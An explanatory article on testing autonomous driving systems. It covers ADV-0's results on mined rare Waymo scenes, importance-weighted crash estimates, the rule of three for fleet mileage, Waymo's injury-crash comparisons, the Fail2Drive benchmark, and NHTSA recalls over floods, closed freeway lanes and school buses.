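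Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A driver who goes from coasting to braking at 4 m/s² within half a second produces a jerk of 8 m/s³, often after noticing a danger late. A near miss is a close call without a collision, and each study sets its own limits. In the ADV-0 experiments, an episode counts as a near miss if the ego avoids a collision but its TTC falls below one second or it comes within half a metre of another road user.

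### ADV-0 on recorded close calls

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also uses 500 additional Waymo segments, held out from training, for a test without generated attacks. Four rules identify the rare events in these segments. The table lists the rules, the number of scenes implied by the published percentages, and the share of near misses when the other vehicles could react to the ego vehicle.

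| Rule for selecting a scene | Share of 500 | Scenes | Trained with ADV-0 | Trained with CAT | Trained on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC below 0.4 seconds | 7.4% | 37 | 65% | 82% | 94% |
| PET below 1 second | 3.4% | 17 | 75% | 92% | 97% |
| Braking above 4 m/s² or jerk above 4 m/s³ | 3.2% | 16 | 55% | 85% | 85% |
| Unusual paths | 5.2% | 26 | 59% | 73% | 82% |

For the last rule, an algorithm sorted the scenes into ten clusters by the shape and speed of the vehicles' paths, and the researchers kept the two sparsest clusters. In total, at most 96 of the 500 scenes qualified, and fewer if any met more than one rule.

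The next table shows averages over the four categories. In the "reactive" runs, the Intelligent Driver Model and a lane-changing rule controlled the other vehicles. In the "replayed" runs, those vehicles followed their recorded trajectories.

| Ego trained with | Near misses, reactive | Near misses, replayed | Lowest TTC, reactive | Time needing emergency braking, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
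| ADV-0 | 63% | 61% | 0.99 s | 34% |
| Hand-written attacks | 74% | 69% | 0.86 s | 49% |
| CAT | 83% | 75% | 0.83 s | 45% |
| Recorded traffic only | 90% | 85% | 0.59 s | 70% |

The last column gives the share of time in which the ego could have avoided a collision only by braking harder than 6 m/s². ADV-0's egos did best on every measure in the table and drove more smoothly than the others. But they still had a near miss in most scenes and needed emergency braking a third of the time. In reactive traffic, five per cent of their jerk readings exceeded about 5 m/s³, while a jerk of 4 m/s³ was enough to classify a recorded scene as extreme.

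With so few scenes, chance could account for some of the differences. If each ego had driven each scene once, the sampling error of the gap between ADV-0 and CAT would be about six percentage points. The gap is 20 points in reactive traffic, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The eight-point lead over the hand-written attacks in replayed traffic is much less certain.

CAT's published rate in the first category is 81.98 per cent, which is 91 of 111, or three runs through 37 scenes. ADV-0's 65.28 per cent matches no whole number out of 111. The researchers may have averaged its results over a different number of runs, but the paper gives no explanation.

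A larger weakness is that the near-miss rate excludes collisions, so an ego that crashed in every scene would have a rate of zero. The paper does not report crash rates for these scenes. The higher TTC and reduced need for emergency braking suggest that ADV-0's egos drove more safely, but these measures cannot replace a count of crashes.

Both kinds of traffic also distort the recorded events. In replayed traffic, the other car repeats its dangerous manoeuvre but can't respond to the ego. In reactive traffic, the car follows rules and may never make the manoeuvre that got the scene selected for the test. In scenes with a short PET, ADV-0's egos therefore faced quite different encounters depending on the kind of traffic. Their lowest TTC averaged 0.49 seconds in reactive traffic and 2.55 seconds in replayed traffic.

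The paper calls the mined set unbiased. The set avoids the bias of an attack generator, but what counts as rare depends on the thresholds, and the dataset was itself selected for interesting driving. All the driving took place in the MetaDrive simulator, so the ego's sensors, vehicle and consequences were simulated, although the recorded positions were real.

None of the four rules requires a crash, so probably nobody died in most of these scenes. Waymo ran a harder version of the test, using reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its driving system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second role is closer to adversarial training because someone else creates the danger. In the first role, a system can avoid many crashes by not speeding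 or running red lights.

### Why a crash rate under attack is not an accident rate

ADV-0's egos crashed in 28.9 per cent of scenes under ADV-0's attacks. This number cannot predict accidents, because the adversary creates dangerous situations far more often than ordinary traffic does. Importance weighting can correct for this if the natural probability of each situation is known. Let $p(Y)$ be the probability of path $Y$ in ordinary traffic and $q(Y)$ its probability in the test. The estimated natural crash rate over $n$ test episodes is

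$$\hat P(\text{crash})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(Y_i)}{q(Y_i)}\,[\text{crash in episode }i]$$

A crash counts for little if the adversary made its cause much more common than it naturally is.

The three-path example from the discussion of the traffic prior shows the effect. In that example, the ego vehicle crashed only when the other car cut in. The table covers 1,000 episodes at τ = 10.

| Path | Natural probability | Probability in the test | Weight | Episodes | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
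|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its lane | 0.90 | 0.342 | 2.63 | 342 | 0 | 0 |
| Drifts | 0.09 | 0.093 | 0.97 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts in | 0.01 | 0.565 | 0.0177 | 565 | 565 | 10 |

The ego crashes in 56.5 per cent of the test episodes, but the weighted estimate is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, which is the true natural rate. The test also needs fewer episodes than sampling ordinary traffic, which would take about 128,000 to estimate the rate equally precisely.

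The accuracy of the estimate depends on the natural probabilities. If real drivers cut in once in a thousand encounters but the prior is one in a hundred, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins is ten times too high. The test must also give some probability to every path that could cause a crash. When ADV-0 always picks the worst candidate, as it did in the attack-strength experiment, all other paths have a test probability of zero, and weighting the results can't show what would have happened on them.

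Long drives are also a problem because the weights of successive choices multiply. If an adversary makes 20 choices in a drive and doubles the probability of each, the drive's weight is less than one millionth. Other drives get very large weights, and a few of them can dominate the estimate.

Feng and colleagues addressed this difficulty in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained background vehicles to depart from normal driving only at critical moments, so most steps kept a weight of one. To make this training possible, they removed the uncritical states from the data and connected the remaining ones. The filtered gradient in Liu and Feng's later theorem about rare events uses the same idea. Feng and colleagues reported that their tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

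ADV-0 cites this work as a way to find rare events faster, but objects that such methods are often confined to testing. Its own selection step also uses importance sampling, but in the opposite direction, to turn ordinary traffic into hostile traffic. It does not convert the resulting crash rates back to rates for ordinary traffic. Calculating accidents per mile would also require knowing how often each type of scene occurs on real roads, and ADV-0's test scenes were chosen for complexity.

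### How many miles are enough

The direct way to measure an accident rate is to drive. Suppose serious events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in $N$ miles is then

$$e^{-\lambda N}$$

This falls to 5 per cent when λN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If a fleet drives $N$ miles without an event, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about $3/N$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

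To show that an event occurs less than once per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one. A single car averaging 30 miles per hour would take more than 1,100 years to drive that far. One event raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

These distances matter because deaths are rare even with human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. It calls this a rate of fatal crashes, but its 2018 figure is 36,560 deaths divided by 3.24 trillion miles, so that figure counts deaths. At the 2022 rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show that it does better than human drivers.

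The calculation assumes a constant rate. A fleet that receives new software every few weeks never drives 300 million miles with one version. Its operator can pool data from several versions, as safety researchers often do, but the result is then an average across past software and could hide a recent change for the worse.

### Waymo's road record

Waymo publishes the most detailed road data of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Even if nobody had died in a crash over that distance, the upper limit by the rule of three would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. Waymo does not compare fatalities separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

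Less severe outcomes are common enough to compare. The table gives crashes per million miles on surface streets, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The reduction in serious crashes corresponds to about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, 8.8 crashes, would be 85 per cent below the benchmark. The reduction in crashes causing any injury has also been stable as the mileage grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the types of crash that automated driving systems have, reports that this reduction was 80 per cent in an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles.

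Such a comparison depends on which human drivers are chosen. Waymo uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to account for them. It does not adjust the rates for serious crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

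Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data contain only annual averages. None of the cities gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a comparison with sober, attentive ones would probably show a smaller gain. Waymo does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that the regulator requires and publishes the list so others can repeat the calculation.

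The reductions vary by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96 per cent fewer than the expected 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 per cent fewer than the expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17 per cent in the benchmark. Without mileage data, that larger share could be mistaken for an increase in such crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot show whether rates rose or fell.

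Waymo's data are strong evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets. But the data reflect the whole service, including its many sensors, remote assistance and limits on where and when the cars drive, so they cannot show how much any one training method contributed. There is no comparable road record for the egos trained with ADV-0 or CAT.

### Dangers other than moving vehicles

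Adversaries like ADV-0's can only move a car that is already in the scene, so they cannot close a lane, flood a road or put an unfamiliar object in the way. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) used the CARLA simulator to test seven learned driving systems on unfamiliar situations, including many of this kind.

The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other keeps the same place and traffic but changes one feature of the situation, for instance by having an animal cross the road instead of a pedestrian. The difference in performance between the two routes measures the effect of that change, separately from the general difficulty of the road.

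On average, the seven systems completed 63 per cent of the familiar routes successfully and 48 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The average relative drop was 22.8 per cent. PlanT 2.0, the strongest system on familiar routes, fell from 85 to 58 per cent. The researchers also extended a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data to handle the new situations. Its success rate fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent, so nearly all the unfamiliar routes were solvable.

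The researchers examined the four strongest systems more closely, using a score that combines completion with driving quality. The score fell by 54 per cent on average when the situation required unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. It fell by 34 per cent when the systems had to steer around something unfamiliar, but by only 7 per cent when they just had to slow down or stop for it.

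In one situation, a wall blocks the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. All four systems fell from near-perfect scores to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, failed to react even though it has a laser scanner that measures distance directly. At another blocked road, it recognised the vehicle in its way but planned to drive on at full speed, so better perception alone would not have prevented the crash.

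PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it does not have to recognise them in images. In one test, the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign in the road, and the system's score dropped from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes at cones, but not to avoid driving into an occupied part of the road.

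Training with adversarial traffic could help with some of the failures. Two systems crashed more often when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did, apparently because only emergency vehicles had done so in their training. Adversarial training could easily include ordinary cars that do this. It would probably help with the printed wall only if it taught the systems a more general rule about stopping for obstacles.

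Gerstenecker and colleagues did not include an ego trained against hostile traffic, so the benchmark does not show how one would perform. They limit their claims to simulation because CARLA is only partly realistic, and they regard robustness there as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road.

### Floods, closed lanes and school buses

Real fleets have encountered similar hazards. US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and these reports describe failures that crash statistics may miss.

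On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Like TransFuser++ at the blocked road, it detected the hazard but made the wrong decision. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

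Freeway construction zones led to a second recall, of 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the system may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

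Adversarial training could make the second cause worse. Suppose an ego vehicle has learned to keep away from hostile cars, and a row of cones separates it from an empty, closed lane. Under ADV-0's reward, it would lose points for hitting a cone or leaving the road, but not for driving between the cones into the closed lane. It could then favour that lane as the safest place to be. More training against hostile drivers would strengthen this preference unless the reward also penalised entering closed lanes.

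Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving on the 25th, but the problem returned. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters story from November 2026, reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a series of such incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States and issued another recall over closed lanes while it was still working on a remedy.

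A separate recall in November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of them. Waymo completed a software update to address this on 6 November. To train for such a case, a simulator would need to represent human signals and what they mean when the person giving them is out of sight.

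These failures are compatible with Waymo's low crash rates. Its published comparison covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the freeway events. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall, so they would not have raised a count of injury crashes even if they had happened on surface streets.

The events also violate the assumption of independence that the mileage arithmetic takes from the rule of three. Thousands of cars run the same software and can fail in the same way when they meet the same conditions. Seven cars entered closed lanes on a single day. A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles in ordinary conditions and still have a fault that appears in many cars at once when a particular hazard arises.

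Waymo's attempt to fix how its cars respond to school buses shows how hard it can be to confirm that a repair has worked. US drivers must wait while a stopped bus has its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded while the arm was still extended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* identifies this as the first known case of the fault. Waymo updated its software late that year. But in November 2026, The Straits Times reports, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles after numerous further violations, most of them after Waymo said the remedy was in place. A car can pass a school bus illegally many times without hitting anyone, so testing this repair requires counting encounters with stopped buses as well as crashes.
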